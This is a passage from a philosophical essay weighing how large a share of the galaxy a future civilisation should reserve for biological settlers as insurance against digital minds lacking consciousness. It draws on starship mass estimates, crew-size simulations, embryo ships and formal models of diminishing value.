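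The argument is weak where it moves from having a desire to having a stake in its satisfaction. In Smallville, the best candidate for an agent's desire is a sentence in its records saying that it desires something. A programmer can write millions of such sentences, and few people will think that the world improves each time one comes true. Someone can accept that the party planner wants a party and still hold that a satisfied desire is good only for a being that can experience something. Digital settlers with long-standing friendships and ambitions would be a more persuasive case than the residents of Smallville, but the same objection would apply.

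Desires are not the only candidate. Caviola and Saad list others from the philosophical literature:

- access consciousness and self-consciousness;
- the ability to reflect on one's goals and assess one's own reasons;
- goods such as knowledge;
- states that resemble experiences physically or functionally, on the assumption that experiences are themselves physical.

The last item is a challenge for people who think that experience is physical and requires biology. Suppose an experience just is a pattern of activity in neural tissue, as in the theory Mogensen describes. A digital settler has the same pattern in another material, playing the same part in the settler's life. A dualist can say that the settler lacks something extra that a living person has. A physicalist who accepts the biological theory has to say that a difference in material makes one galaxy full of value and another worthless.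 She can hold this view, since people do care about differences that seem small from outside, but it is much less obvious than the claim that zombies don't matter because they feel nothing.

Most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed thought it unlikely that a computer system could have welfare without any capacity for experience. The median estimate was 10% and the mean 19.7%. Only 50 of the 67 respondents answered the question, and Caviola and Saad judge from the written comments that many were not well informed about it. Those who tied welfare to experience said very little about other possible bases for welfare.

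Suppose someone with linear values is certain that computers cannot feel but gives 10% credence to the view that digital lives are worth just as much anyway. With k = 100, an all-digital galaxy has an expected value of 10 for her, and a biological galaxy is worth 1. The break-even credence is 1/k, the same as for the view that digital minds have experiences. This calculation averages over moral uncertainty in the same way as factual uncertainty, which some philosophers reject. It also assumes that the unfelt lives would go well, since a galaxy of frustrated desires would be bad on the same theory.

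For people who want insurance because a worthless galaxy would be so much worse than a mediocre one, the 10% chance of unfelt value matters less. With q = 0.8, it cuts the chance of a worthless galaxy from 20% to 18%. Greater confidence in substrate independence would cut it much further. Someone persuaded by Chalmers to raise q to 0.95 would put the chance at 5%, or 4.5% with the possibility of unfelt value included. Someone fully convinced that satisfied desires are enough for value doesn't need this insurance, provided the digital minds have desires and get most of what they want.

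Other moral views increase the need for insurance. McClelland assumes that a being matters only if some of its experiences feel good or bad. He uses Chalmers's example of "Vulcans", who are conscious but feel neither pleasure nor distress. If Vulcans are possible, digital settlers could have experiences and the galaxy could still be worthless on this view. The chance that the settlers' lives have value would then be lower than q, unless the engineers had built them to enjoy something.

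## What biological settlers would cost

However likely it is that digital minds feel nothing, the resources needed to insure against it depend on how heavy the settlers are, how fast they travel, and how much energy and material they need once they arrive. Over the lifetime of a star, the journey uses very little compared with keeping people alive there, and k measures the resources used to keep them alive. The ratio of 10^15 that follows from Bostrom's 2003 figures greatly overstates the resources that living people need.

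### Seeds of a few grams

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to launch probes at every galaxy still within reach. Each probe would deliver a replicator, a machine that uses local rock and sunlight to build copies of itself and anything else it carries plans for. They set the replicator's mass at 30 grams, including its artificial intelligence and manipulator arms, partly by comparison with an acorn, which can weigh a gram and still grow into an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 with very conservative assumptions. Nobody has built a replicator of either size. The calculation assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and to automate any task that a person can perform.

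A fixed launcher near the Sun would get the probes up to speed, so they would need to carry fuel only for slowing down. A 30-gram replicator travelling at half the speed of light with a fission rocket would have a launch mass of about 35 tonnes. The launch mass would be 15 tonnes with a fusion rocket at 80% of the speed of light, and 5 kilograms with an antimatter rocket at 99%. To power the launches, Armstrong and Sandberg imagine taking Mercury apart over about 31 years and turning half of it into solar collectors around the Sun. Sending two fusion probes to each of 760 million galaxies would then take six hours of the Sun's output, or 11,400 years of it with 500-tonne replicators.

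Digital passengers would add almost nothing to these masses. If a brain's connections fit into 100 terabytes, a gram of diamond that stored data in its pattern of carbon isotopes could hold the brain data of everyone in Britain. After landing, the replicator would build the computers to run the passengers' minds.

### Ships for living crews

Armstrong and Sandberg mention a crewed version, with human couples, life support and a factory on board. They estimate its mass at thousands of tonnes and set it aside because it would accelerate slowly and have many social problems. Most published designs for multi-generation ships are much heavier. Hein, Smith and colleagues (2020) collected several in *World ships*, and the table compares three of them with the probes. The masses include propellant, and the travel times ignore speeding up and slowing down.

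| Design | What travels | Mass at launch | Speed (share of light speed) | Time to cover 10 light years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimatter probe | 30 g replicator | 5 kg | 99% | 10 years |
| Fusion probe | 30 g replicator | 15 tonnes | 80% | 12.5 years |
| Fission probe | 30 g replicator | 35 tonnes | 50% | 20 years |
| Enzmann ship | 20,000 people, growing to 200,000 | 3.3 million tonnes | 0.9% | 1,100 years |
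| Torus ship | 100,000 people | 60 million tonnes | 1% | 1,000 years |
| "Wet world" ship | 250,000 people | 11 trillion tonnes | 0.5% | 2,000 years |

The crewed designs differ so much mainly because their designers gave people different amounts of room. The torus ship, a stack of rotating rings, houses people about as densely as a town and needs 100 tonnes of ship per person before propellant. The "wet world" is a huge cylinder filled mostly with water that needs nearly nine million tonnes per person.

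A ship of this size would also need constant repair. An earlier study by Hein and others found that a world ship would need about three components replaced every second to have a 99.99% chance of lasting the trip, and one every twenty seconds to have an 85% chance. Hein and colleagues conclude that no crew could keep up and that the ship would need an advanced artificial intelligence to maintain it. So even the most traditional biological settlers would depend on a machine, though it would need only to be competent, not conscious.

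One group of researchers estimates that a world ship would cost about 10^16 dollars. If the world set aside 1% of its income for one, they estimate it could afford the ship some time between 2300 and 3000, depending on economic growth. They expect easier ways of sending people to be available by then.

### How many people a ship needs

Estimates of the minimum crew range from 98 people to 44,000. The lowest comes from *Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018), which simulated a voyage to Proxima Centauri b, the nearest known planet outside the Solar System. At the assumed speed of 200 kilometres a second, about the fastest that NASA's Parker Solar Probe was due to reach, the trip takes 6,300 years. The ship holds up to 500 people. Couples may have children only between the ages of 32 and 40, nobody may have a child with a relative, and a disaster kills 30% of the crew in year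 2500. The program counts the population each year, allowing women three children on average if the ship is less than 90% full and no new pregnancies if it is fuller.

All 100 simulated voyages succeeded with 98 founders, and about half succeeded with 50. The flexible birth rule mattered more than crew size. Under a fixed rule of about two children per woman, born when she was between 35 and 40, a crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the journey, and even a crew of 14,000 died out by about year 1300.

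The simulation leaves out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift (the random loss of gene variants from small populations), so Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit. Cameron Smith, an anthropologist, thought settlers should arrive with a breeding population of about 10,000, roughly what humans have had through most of their evolution. Expecting at least one catastrophe on the way, he calculated that 14,000 to 44,000 people should depart. Smith and Marin have since written *World ships* together. *World ships* gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000 for genetic health, but leaves open how many people it takes to pass on the skills for running a ship and founding a colony.

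The larger figures seem the better guide for insurance, because settlers meant to carry a civilisation's conscious life for millions of years should number more than the minimum needed to avoid inbreeding. At the torus ship's 100 tonnes per person, room for 500 people comes to 50,000 tonnes and room for 44,000 comes to 4.4 million tonnes, but the difference would be negligible for a civilisation that can dismantle Mercury.

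The energy needed is similarly modest. If the torus ship burned all its 50 million tonnes of propellant at the fusion efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, it would release about 1.7 × 10^25 joules. The energy per founder would supply five million people with 10 kilowatts each for a century, but the Sun emits the ship's total in a twentieth of a second. Sending such a ship to each of ten million stars, the 0.01% of the Milky Way discussed earlier, would take as much energy as the Sun emits in five days.

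Sending settlers to other galaxies would take far more energy. If the 500-tonne case is scaled up to a ten-million-tonne ship at the same 80% of light speed, reaching the same 760 million galaxies would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in about 230 million years. A civilisation that wanted people to live that far away would therefore have good reason to send something lighter than living people.

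### Embryos and stored genomes

A ship could carry frozen embryos and grow them on arrival. Crowl, Hunt and Hein (2012), in *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck*, argue that this eases the problems of speed, vehicle mass and propulsion, because frozen embryos don't age during the trip. *HERITAGE* (2017), Marin's first paper on his simulation, also notes that embryo ships could reduce the required size and speed to feasible levels. An embryo weighs almost nothing, so the freezer, the shielding and the machines that raise the children would make up nearly all of the payload. Those machines might fit within Freitas's 500 tonnes, but nobody seems to have designed them in enough detail to tell.

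Freezing embryos is the best-tested part of the plan. *Android Noahs and embryo Arks* (Edwards, 2021), a review of the idea, cites a report of a woman who gave birth from an embryo frozen for 24 years. According to an article on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, embryos might survive a transit of several hundred years, but nobody knows how long they last. Radiation is one reason to doubt that they would survive, because a frozen cell cannot repair its DNA.

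Stored genomes would avoid that problem, since a computer can check its data against spare copies and correct the errors. A person's genome takes about 1.2 × 10^10 bits. At the storage density of DNA, which Armstrong and Sandberg put at 9 × 10^20 bits per gram, one gram could hold about 76 billion genomes. Machines at the destination would have to write each genome out as DNA and put it into a working human egg cell, which they would have to make or bring frozen. If they could do this, transmitters at home might send new genomes by radio, at the speed of light, to machines that had already arrived.

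Nobody has yet grown a human from embryo to birth outside a womb. Edwards wrote in 2021 that no artificial uterus could do this, though he thought infertility treatment might soon produce one that could. The experiments he cites include a device that kept extremely premature lambs alive, but it replaced the womb only for the end of pregnancy. Genetic Literacy Project's *Starship “Egg”* predicts that early artificial wombs will need medical staff, which an embryo ship would not have.

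### If machines go first

The heaviest parts of a world ship exist because its crew must live aboard for a thousand years and then build a home with what they brought. If a replicator works at the destination for decades first, the home can be ready before any people leave. Hein and colleagues estimate that building space colonies would take decades and terraforming even an easy planet would take centuries. Naturally habitable planets are rare, and any life already on one might be incompatible with ours. Space colonies need only raw materials and a star, so robots could build them almost anywhere, but each might last only centuries or millennia before the robots had to rebuild it.

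Replicators at the destination could also build a laser or particle beam to slow an arriving ship, which could then leave most of its braking fuel behind. By the rocket equation that Armstrong and Sandberg use, a fusion ship that carries its own braking fuel needs a launch mass more than three times its final mass to travel at 10% of light speed, and nearly 700 times to travel at 50%. A crew could not use an ordinary electromagnetic gun at either end, because reaching a tenth of light speed at a comfortable one g takes five weeks and covers about 300 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A beam would have to push the ship all that way. At that speed, the trip to Proxima Centauri would take about 42 years, so a crew of adults could live to see the end of it.

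With that help, crewed travel costs little more than the ship. What remains is mostly delay and risk.

The delay would waste little of the stars' energy. Ten million stars lie within roughly a thousand light years of the Sun, so ships at 1% of light speed would need up to 100,000 years to reach them all. Even a star with only five billion years left, like the Sun, would emit at most about 0.002% of its remaining output in that time. The delay is dangerous only if someone else takes the stars first, which digital settlers could easily do because their ships are fifty or a hundred times faster. An agreement to leave those stars alone would have to be made before the first launch.

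The risk to the first children is harder to price. Machines would have to feed them, comfort them, teach them to speak and settle their quarrels, with no adult human within light years. *Starship “Egg”* mentions robot or android nannies, videos and perhaps holograms, and admits that the idea brings *Lord of the Flies* to mind. Companies could test artificial wombs on Earth, where doctors could step in, but testing machine nannies would mean deliberately depriving a child of human parents, which few people would allow.

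There are ways to reduce the risk. A few dozen adults could travel with the embryos and raise the first generation, while the frozen embryos supplied the genetic variety for which Smith wanted thousands of founders. Edwards similarly proposes starting by replacing some of the adults in survival missions, such as underground bunkers, with frozen embryos, and leaving ships run entirely by androids for later. Alternatively, a civilisation could send embryos to two or three nearby stars and wait a generation to hear how the children turned out. A thirty-year delay would be negligible, and launching ten million nurseries at once would be reckless because any harm done by the machines' methods would be repeated everywhere.

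A machine that could raise a child well would have to be about as capable as the digital minds whose experience is in doubt. The children would probably love it and believe that it loved them, so they might be less likely than anyone else to worry that it felt nothing.

### How many people a star can support

The ratio of 10^15 compares a star full of computers with a star that has 10 billion people on one planet, so it compares civilisations at very different levels of technology. The computers use a planet's whole mass and, presumably, much of the star's light, while the people use only their planet's surface. A planet like the Earth catches about one part in two billion of its star's light.

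Suppose instead that biological settlers live in space habitats and use all the light. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts. If each person uses 10 kilowatts, an assumed figure close to what an average American uses today, then

4 × 10^26 W ÷ 10^4 W per person = 4 × 10^22 people.

Bostrom's 2003 computer runs 10^25 minds. Dividing 10^25 by 4 × 10^22 gives k = 250.

If the computer uses all the light too, each digital mind gets 40 watts, and k is the power a living person needs divided by the power a digital mind needs. Both power figures are uncertain. A person eats about 100 watts' worth of food, but ordinary crops turn only about 1% of sunlight into food, so feeding one person from a field would take 10 kilowatts of sunlight, with nothing left for air, heat or industry. Settlers with only 10 kilowatts each would need better ways of making food. The figure of 40 watts per digital mind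 is based on a brain performing 10^17 operations a second. At the bottom of Bostrom's range, 10^14, each mind needs only 0.04 watts. His later estimates, which allow for more efficient computers, lower this to about 0.004 watts.

| Power per living person | Digital mind at 40 W | Digital mind at 0.04 W | Digital mind at 0.004 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 25 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 10 kW | 250 | 250,000 | 2.5 million |
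| 100 kW | 2,500 | 2.5 million | 25 million |
| 16 MW | 400,000 | 400 million | 4 billion |

The bottom row shows what each person gets if 11 billion people share all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, used that density to estimate how many people the Solar System could hold. He multiplied 11 billion by two billion, the ratio of the Sun's whole output to the Earth's share of it, and got about 2 × 10^19. For digital minds he assumed 20 watts each, the power of a human brain, and 1% of the Sun's output. That gave him about 10^23, or about 5,000 times as many. The ratio would be close to a million if the digital minds also had all the sunlight.

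The ratio of a billion for the Milky Way also comes from Newberry, but it seems to be a mistake. He says he multiplied his Solar System estimate by the number of stars to get about 10^25 biological people at a time. Multiplying 2 × 10^19 by 10^11 stars gives 2 × 10^30 instead. His digital figure of 10^34 is correct by the same method, so the ratio for the galaxy should also be about 5,000. Newberry calls his report a working draft that probably contains errors, and this one doesn't affect his main conclusion that the future could be vast.

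Material might run out before light does. At the torus ship's 100 tonnes per person, habitats for 4 × 10^22 people would have twice the mass of Jupiter. Radiation shielding makes up more than 90% of that ship's mass, and gas planets could supply much of it because hydrogen is a good shield. But even 10 tonnes of structure per person comes to 67 Earths, far more than the Solar System's rocky planets contain. If the "large planet" in Bostrom's estimate is as heavy as Jupiter, each digital mind needs about 190 kilograms of computer, so a biological person needs 50 to 500 times as much mass. That range includes the ratio of 250, though a shortage of rock would lower both populations.

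Based on the table, a plausible range seems to be a few hundred to a few million. A few hundred is probably near the bottom, since it assumes frugal people and rather wasteful computers. The running example's k = 100 is therefore generous to biological settlers, but not absurd.

This changes nothing for someone with linear values and a credence of 0.8 in digital experience. At k = 250, the break-even credence is 0.4%, so she still sends computers everywhere. It matters a great deal to someone who gives digital experience a chance of one in a hundred trillion. That chance was enough to send computers to every star at k = 10^15, but it is far too small at k = 2.5 million, so she keeps all the stars for people. Much of the worry about tiny probabilities in the case for digital settlers came from comparing computers around a whole star with people on one planet. Waiting for a theory of consciousness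 also becomes worthwhile for longer. If each year of delay loses a billionth of the reachable resources, the break-even wait rises from a few seconds to about a century at k = 2.5 million and about a million years at k = 250.

People could also share a star with computers. Leaving a gap in the solar collectors so that sunlight reached one inhabited planet would reduce the computers' power by about one part in two billion. With ten billion people at each of the galaxy's 10^11 stars, the population would be 10^21, and the computers would lose light equal to the output of about 50 stars. The people would be surrounded by digital settlers with two billion times their energy, so this arrangement suits those who trust the digital settlers and doubt only that they are conscious.

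### Where 10^58 comes from

Bostrom's later estimates, in *Superintelligence*, make the gap look even wider. Newberry reports them as at least 10^35 possible lives over the whole future if everyone is biological and at least 10^58 if people can be digital. The ratio of these lower bounds is 10^23, a hundred million times the 2003 ratio. Newberry warns that Bostrom did not intend the two figures as a scaling law.

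Three assumptions account for nearly all of the gap:

- Only a tenth of stars have a planet that people could live on, or could make habitable, while computers can use every star. That contributes a factor of 10.
- People live at each habitable star for a billion years, while the computers run for as long as a star shines, which Bostrom puts at roughly 30 billion. That contributes a factor of about 30.
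- One billion people live at each habitable star at any time, against about 10^29 digital minds. That contributes a factor of 10^20.

These multiply to 3 × 10^22, and the rounding in Bostrom's totals accounts for the rest. The first two factors have little to do with how efficient digital minds are, because people in space habitats could use every star for as long as it shone. The billion in the third is less than the Earth's present population and, as Newberry points out, below almost every published estimate of how many people the Earth could support. Bostrom chose low figures so that sceptics would accept his totals. He acknowledged that space habitats would raise the biological total by many orders of magnitude.

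If people use the star's whole output at 10 kilowatts each, the 10^23 falls to the 2.5 million in the table. The remaining gap is a real difference in efficiency. The 10^58 figure is based on the assumption that computers work close to the physical minimum of energy per calculation, and human bodies have no comparable room for improvement.

### Cheaper substitutes

If living people need hundreds or millions of times as many resources as digital ones, a civilisation might look for a substitute that does part of their job with fewer. The least demanding substitute is to send the means of making people without using them. Every digital settlement could keep a vault of embryos or genomes, with machines to grow people from them and instructions to do so if anyone ever showed that computers cannot feel. The vault would use almost none of the star's energy, so even on a linear view it would sacrifice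 almost nothing at the time of settlement.

The vault would work well if the truth came out later and the settlers accepted it. It would not help in the case that worries Shiller, in which nobody ever finds out, or in which minds that feel nothing keep insisting that they do. If the settlers felt nothing, there would be no experience there until somebody opened the vault. An automatic system could get around the settlers' reluctance, for instance by growing a first generation after ten thousand years unless they had proved by then that they could feel. But the settlers would control the vault, and if they were convinced of their own consciousness, they would have good reason to cancel the order. Edwards suggests keeping embryos in Earth orbit to repopulate the planet after an extinction. That would protect human life at one planet, whatever happened elsewhere.

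An even cheaper plan would spread life without people. Centauri Dreams' *Engineered Exogenesis* (2019) proposes sending thousands or millions of tiny robots carrying engineered genetic material to promising planets. The plan imitates plants, which make far more seeds than will ever sprout. The Oxford Scientist's *Seeding humanity* notes that spreading life brings nobody closer to an interstellar human civilisation. After hundreds of millions of years, evolution might produce animals that feel, but the senders would have no control over whether those animals' lives were worth living, and wild animals' lives might contain more pain than pleasure.

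Leaving some stars empty would let the civilisation fill them later with computers if digital minds turn out to feel, or with people if not, whereas stars already full of biological settlers could be hard to convert. The light of the empty stars would be wasted in the meantime. Keeping 1% of Sun-like stars empty for a million years would waste about two millionths of the galaxy's remaining light, and less if the civilisation chose small red stars, which shine for trillions of years. Empty stars need guards, though, and they have no value while they stay empty. Like the vault, they help only if somebody eventually learns the answer and is willing to act on it. If the only minds left by then were digital ones that felt nothing, they would probably settle the reserved stars themselves.

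Artificial minds on other hardware would bring benefits immediately. Armstrong and Sandberg note in passing that a replicator's intelligence could be programmed living cells or a modified animal brain instead of a standard computer. Settlers built this way might feel even if no software can. They could also need little power, because a human brain uses only about 20 watts, half of what each of Bostrom's 2003 digital minds would get. Making food for the cells would take more power. If a machine could do it at 10% efficiency, each brain would need 200 watts, and 50 brains could live on the power used by one person at 10 kilowatts.

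How much protection such minds would offer depends on why computers lack consciousness, if they do. Chips wired like a brain would protect against several of the explanations already discussed, but they would not help if experience requires life. Artificial minds made of living neurons would protect against that too, unless Seth is right that feelings grow out of keeping a body alive, in which case a brain in a tank might feel little or nothing. Safer settlers are more like ordinary human beings and need more power, from 20 watts for a brain-like chip to 200 for living neurons and 10,000 for a person with a house and a garden. Varied digital designs, the other kind of diversification, would need less power than any of these but offer no protection if no computer can feel.

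## How large a biological share the risk justifies

Sending some living people to the stars insures a civilisation against the possibility that digital minds lack consciousness. If digital minds do feel, the civilisation gives up the extra digital life those stars could have supported, but if they don't, it still has the biological life there. When k is 100, each star reserved for people means a net loss equal to the life on 99 biological stars if digital minds feel, and saves one star's worth of biological life if they don't.

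A civilisation rich in conscious digital minds would hardly notice the 0.01% reserve that Shulman and Bostrom describe, but the reserve could still be a bad choice. Giving a star to biological settlers might lose 99 units of conscious life if digital minds are conscious and gain only one if they are not. If digital minds are also four times as likely to be conscious as not, the reserve is worthwhile only if a unit of life matters at least 396 times as much when digital minds lack consciousness as when they have it. Whether it does depends on how fast the value of extra life diminishes.

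### The best share

Let x be the amount of conscious life in the galaxy, on a scale where a galaxy of biological people has 1, and let u(x) be the value of having that much. The best biological share is the s that maximises

q u(k(1 − s) + s) + (1 − q) u(s).

A convenient family of curves for u is

u(x) = x^(1 − g)/(1 − g),

which economists use to describe how the worth of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. The number g measures how fast value diminishes. Each time the amount of life doubles, the value of adding a little more falls by a factor of 2^g. At g = 0 it does not fall at all, and value is linear. At g = 0.5 it falls to about 71% of what it was, at g = 1 to a half and at g = 2 to a quarter. (At g = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the logarithm of x takes its place.)

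The civilisation should keep moving stars from computers to people until the last star it moves gains as much, on average, as it loses. In symbols,

(1 − q) u′(s) = q(k − 1) u′(k(1 − s) + s),

where u′ is the value of a little more life. The left side is the payout on one more unit of reserve and the right side is the premium, each weighted by its probability. For this family of curves u′(x) is x^(−g), and the condition becomes

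s = k/(k − 1 + R), with R = [q(k − 1)/(1 − q)]^(1/g).

R is the ratio of the life the galaxy should hold if digital minds feel to the life it should hold if they don't. In the running example, the expression in square brackets equals 396, as in the householder's case, so R is about 157,000 when g is 0.5, 396 when g is 1, and 20 when g is 2. As g approaches 0, R grows without limit and s approaches 0, which matches the break-even rule.

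The table gives the best share for two values of k and three credences. Nobody has measured g, which is a moral judgment.

| k | q | g = 0 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 1% | 50.5% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.06% | 20% | 84% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 10^15 | 0.5 | 0 | 10^-15 | 50% | all but 3 × 10^-8 |
| 10^15 | 0.8 | 0 | 6 × 10^-17 | 20% | all but 6 × 10^-8 |
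| 10^15 | 0.99 | 0 | 10^-19 | 1% | all but 3 × 10^-7 |

A person with logarithmic value who moves from even odds to 99% confidence that digital minds are conscious should cut the reserve from half the galaxy to a hundredth of it. But two people who agree that q is 0.8 and k is 100 can want reserves that differ by a factor of more than a thousand, because one has a g of 0.5 and the other a g of 2. At k = 10^15, the person with the lower g would leave biological people a few millionths of one star's output, while the person with the higher g would leave computers about 6,000 stars in the whole Milky Way. No credence in the table brings them noticeably closer. Research on consciousness might change q, but it would not determine what g should be.

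The logarithmic column hardly changes with k. When k is large, a galaxy of conscious digital minds holds almost exactly k(1 − s) units of life, whose logarithm is ln k + ln(1 − s). The ln k term is the same for every share, so it doesn't affect which share is best. The rest of the expected value is q ln(1 − s) + (1 − q) ln s, which is largest when s equals 1 − q. A gambler with logarithmic value would likewise divide his whole stake between heads and tails according to how likely he thinks each is, whatever odds the bookmaker offers.

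A reserve of 0.01% is the best choice for someone with a g of about 0.43 if k is 100, or about 0.82 if k is 10^15. It is far too small for someone with logarithmic value. At q = 0.8 and k = 100, she would prefer a galaxy a third of the size with a fifth of it reserved for people to a full-sized galaxy with a 0.01% reserve.

Curves with a g of 1 or more make a galaxy with no conscious life infinitely bad, so the smallest doubt about digital minds rules out sending only computers. Few people believe that. The infinity disappears if some people stay on Earth, since x then never reaches zero, but the best share hardly changes. Ten billion people on one planet amount to about 10^-11 of a biological galaxy, and the best share under the logarithmic curve is still 20%.

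### What linear value demands

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) compare how hard it would be, on different views of how value scales, to reach a future at least half as good as the best one humanity could achieve. They find this very hard on linear views, where value grows in proportion to the resources used. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

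Using all the galaxies would not be enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect value to be fat-tailed, with a few uses of the same resources far better than nearly all the others. They cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the runner-up. They also quote Dostoevsky, who described moments of epileptic bliss for which one could give up ten years of life, though they doubt he would have made the trade. If they are right, the objection to biological settlers on a linear view also applies to many other uses of the galaxies. Even a galaxy of contented digital minds would be a near-total loss if another design could have produced a thousand times as much value from the same stars.

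They then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, living on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They compare this with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of producing a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If value is linear, the gamble is better. Assuming the near-best future fills the 10^22 stars within reach and the utopia counts as one star, the gamble is worth about 10^17 times as much. Conclusions like this are a main reason for thinking that value has an upper limit.

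The curves that favour a moderate biological share are the ones that Moorhouse and MacAskill take least seriously. They think that value that grows ever more slowly but never stops growing, as it does when g is 0.5 or 1, has most of the problems of both linear and bounded views. It favours gambling on tiny chances of enormous payoffs, as a linear view does, and makes the worth of one star depend on what is happening at others, as a bounded view does. This objection seems a little hasty, because a bounded curve could follow a logarithm between one planet and one galaxy and flatten out later. Someone can therefore use a logarithmic curve over that range without committing to what happens at 10^50 galaxies.

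Linear principles might also lead to diminishing returns in practice. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a utilitarian who thinks it might be possible to create infinite value. She would use her first galaxies for the method most likely to work and later ones for less likely methods, so each galaxy would add less than the one before. This gives her no reason to send people, since she would use the galaxies for something much stranger than biological or digital settlers.

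### Life beyond our reach

The most natural way to limit value is to put an upper limit on the value of the whole universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, on such a view, value would still rise almost linearly with what we add. The universe is probably much bigger than the part we can observe, and it may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Anything we do adds very little to that total, and a short enough stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

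Suppose the rest of the universe holds an amount b of conscious life that the civilisation cannot affect, and add b to the total whether or not digital minds are conscious. The best biological share is then zero whenever b is at least k/(R − 1). In the running example, that threshold is 0.06% of a biological galaxy when g is 0.5, a quarter of one when g is 1, and about five when g is 2. A person with logarithmic value (g = 1) who was sure that living aliens filled half of a single galaxy, however distant, should therefore send only computers. If g is 2 and k is 10^15, the threshold is 16 million biological galaxies.

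Variable-value views multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises and then levels off, so a happy life adds a lot to a small population and very little to a large one. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that if enough other beings exist whatever we do, such a view ranks our options almost as a simple sum would, with each new life counting for the amount by which its welfare exceeds the average among those other beings. The value of extra lives would then grow in proportion to their number, as it does on a linear view, but settlers whose lives were worse than that average would make the world worse.

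They cannot say in general how many other beings it takes, because the function may not level off until the population is enormous and the number also depends on which options are being compared. Still, they think the universe's existing population is large enough to matter. They point to the trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals alive on Earth at any time in its recent history, and to the hundreds of billions of galaxies we can observe.

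These arguments hold only if life elsewhere is conscious whether or not computers can be. Other civilisations may have faced the same choice and filled their galaxies with computers. If they did, and digital minds feel nothing, those galaxies contain no more consciousness than ours would, and b is small in the one case where a biological reserve would help. For someone who rejects linear value, the case for a reserve therefore depends on how much biological life the universe contains, which nobody knows.

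### A ceiling on the difference we make

Someone who wants a low ceiling on value can apply it only to the difference our own civilisation makes, ignoring the rest of the universe. Suppose the value of that difference grows in proportion to the amount of conscious life until there is as much as three galaxies of biological people would contain, and then stops growing. Reserving three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies for biological people, a share of 1.5 × 10^-10, would reach the ceiling even if no digital minds were conscious. If digital minds are conscious, they would far exceed the ceiling without those three galaxies, so the reserve would lose no value. It is therefore worth having unless we are certain that digital minds are conscious. A larger reserve would do no harm, but it would add no value.

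A much higher ceiling can justify a much larger share. Suppose the ceiling is half the value the reachable universe could hold if it were full of digital minds, and k = 100. Digital minds could reach the ceiling with about half the galaxies, so the civilisation could give the other half to people without losing any value. If digital minds turned out to feel nothing, those people would achieve 1% of the maximum value. If the ceiling were so high that digital minds needed every galaxy to reach it, the view would be linear in practice, and the best share would be zero again.

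The first of Moorhouse and MacAskill's two objections to low ceilings concerns suffering. Suppose a view totals good and bad things separately and limits each total, with one solar system's worth of either enough to get at least halfway to its limit. A civilisation spread over 10^22 stars then loses more than half of its possible value if just one part in 10^22 of it is bad. Settling more stars than are needed to reach the ceiling would add nothing good and probably some misery, so the best policy might be to leave the rest empty. If the view instead subtracts bad from good before applying the limit, enough happy galaxies could exactly offset a million galaxies of suffering. That future would be as bad as extinction, yet adding one more happy solar system would make it nearly ideal.

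The second objection is that such views can prefer an option that is worse for the world. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coin toss. If an agent does nothing, the world will be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A makes it worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails, and option B makes it worth 10 on heads and, say, 21 on tails. B is better for the world, since both options give an even chance of 10 and B's other outcome is 21 instead of 20. But A certainly improves the world by 10, while B improves it by either nothing or 21. The agent will choose A if the value she places on the difference she makes levels off quickly enough as that difference grows. If she values it by its square root, for instance, A scores 3.2 on average and B scores 2.3.

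Many people probably want a biological reserve for much the same reason that they divide their donations. Greaves and colleagues imagine Mustafa, who has $1,000 and two charities to choose from, each with a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Dividing the money might cut the chance that his gift does nothing from 50% to 25%, but he expects to do slightly more good by giving it all to one charity. They think dividing it makes sense only if he cares about the risk to his own contribution, and they do not regard that concern as pure benevolence. The forum post *Better difference-making views* suggests repairs to views that include this concern, such as not treating inaction as the baseline for every comparison.

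Another of their objections is much weaker when applied to settlers. Two donors, Rio and Renzo, can each either save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or gamble on saving four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will pay off. If both donors play safe, they save four lives and cause harm twice, whereas if both gamble, they save four lives and cause no harm. Playing safe is a mistake in this case because one gamble's success makes up for the other's failure. Fleets of digital settlers would not make up for each other's failures, since they all depend on the same unknown fact, whether digital minds are conscious.

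### Aversion to risk about value itself

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Greaves said that wanting to be certain that you yourself make a difference is not what people normally mean by risk aversion. A person can instead be averse to risk about how well the whole world goes, and the objections in the last few paragraphs do not apply to this kind of risk aversion.

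This attitude also differs from thinking that each additional world adds less value. Someone can believe that the thousandth inhabited world adds exactly as much as the first and still prefer a safe total to a risky one with a higher average. The distinction is meaningful only if value can be measured by something other than people's choices between gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value by those choices, so for them risk aversion appears as a bend in the curve.

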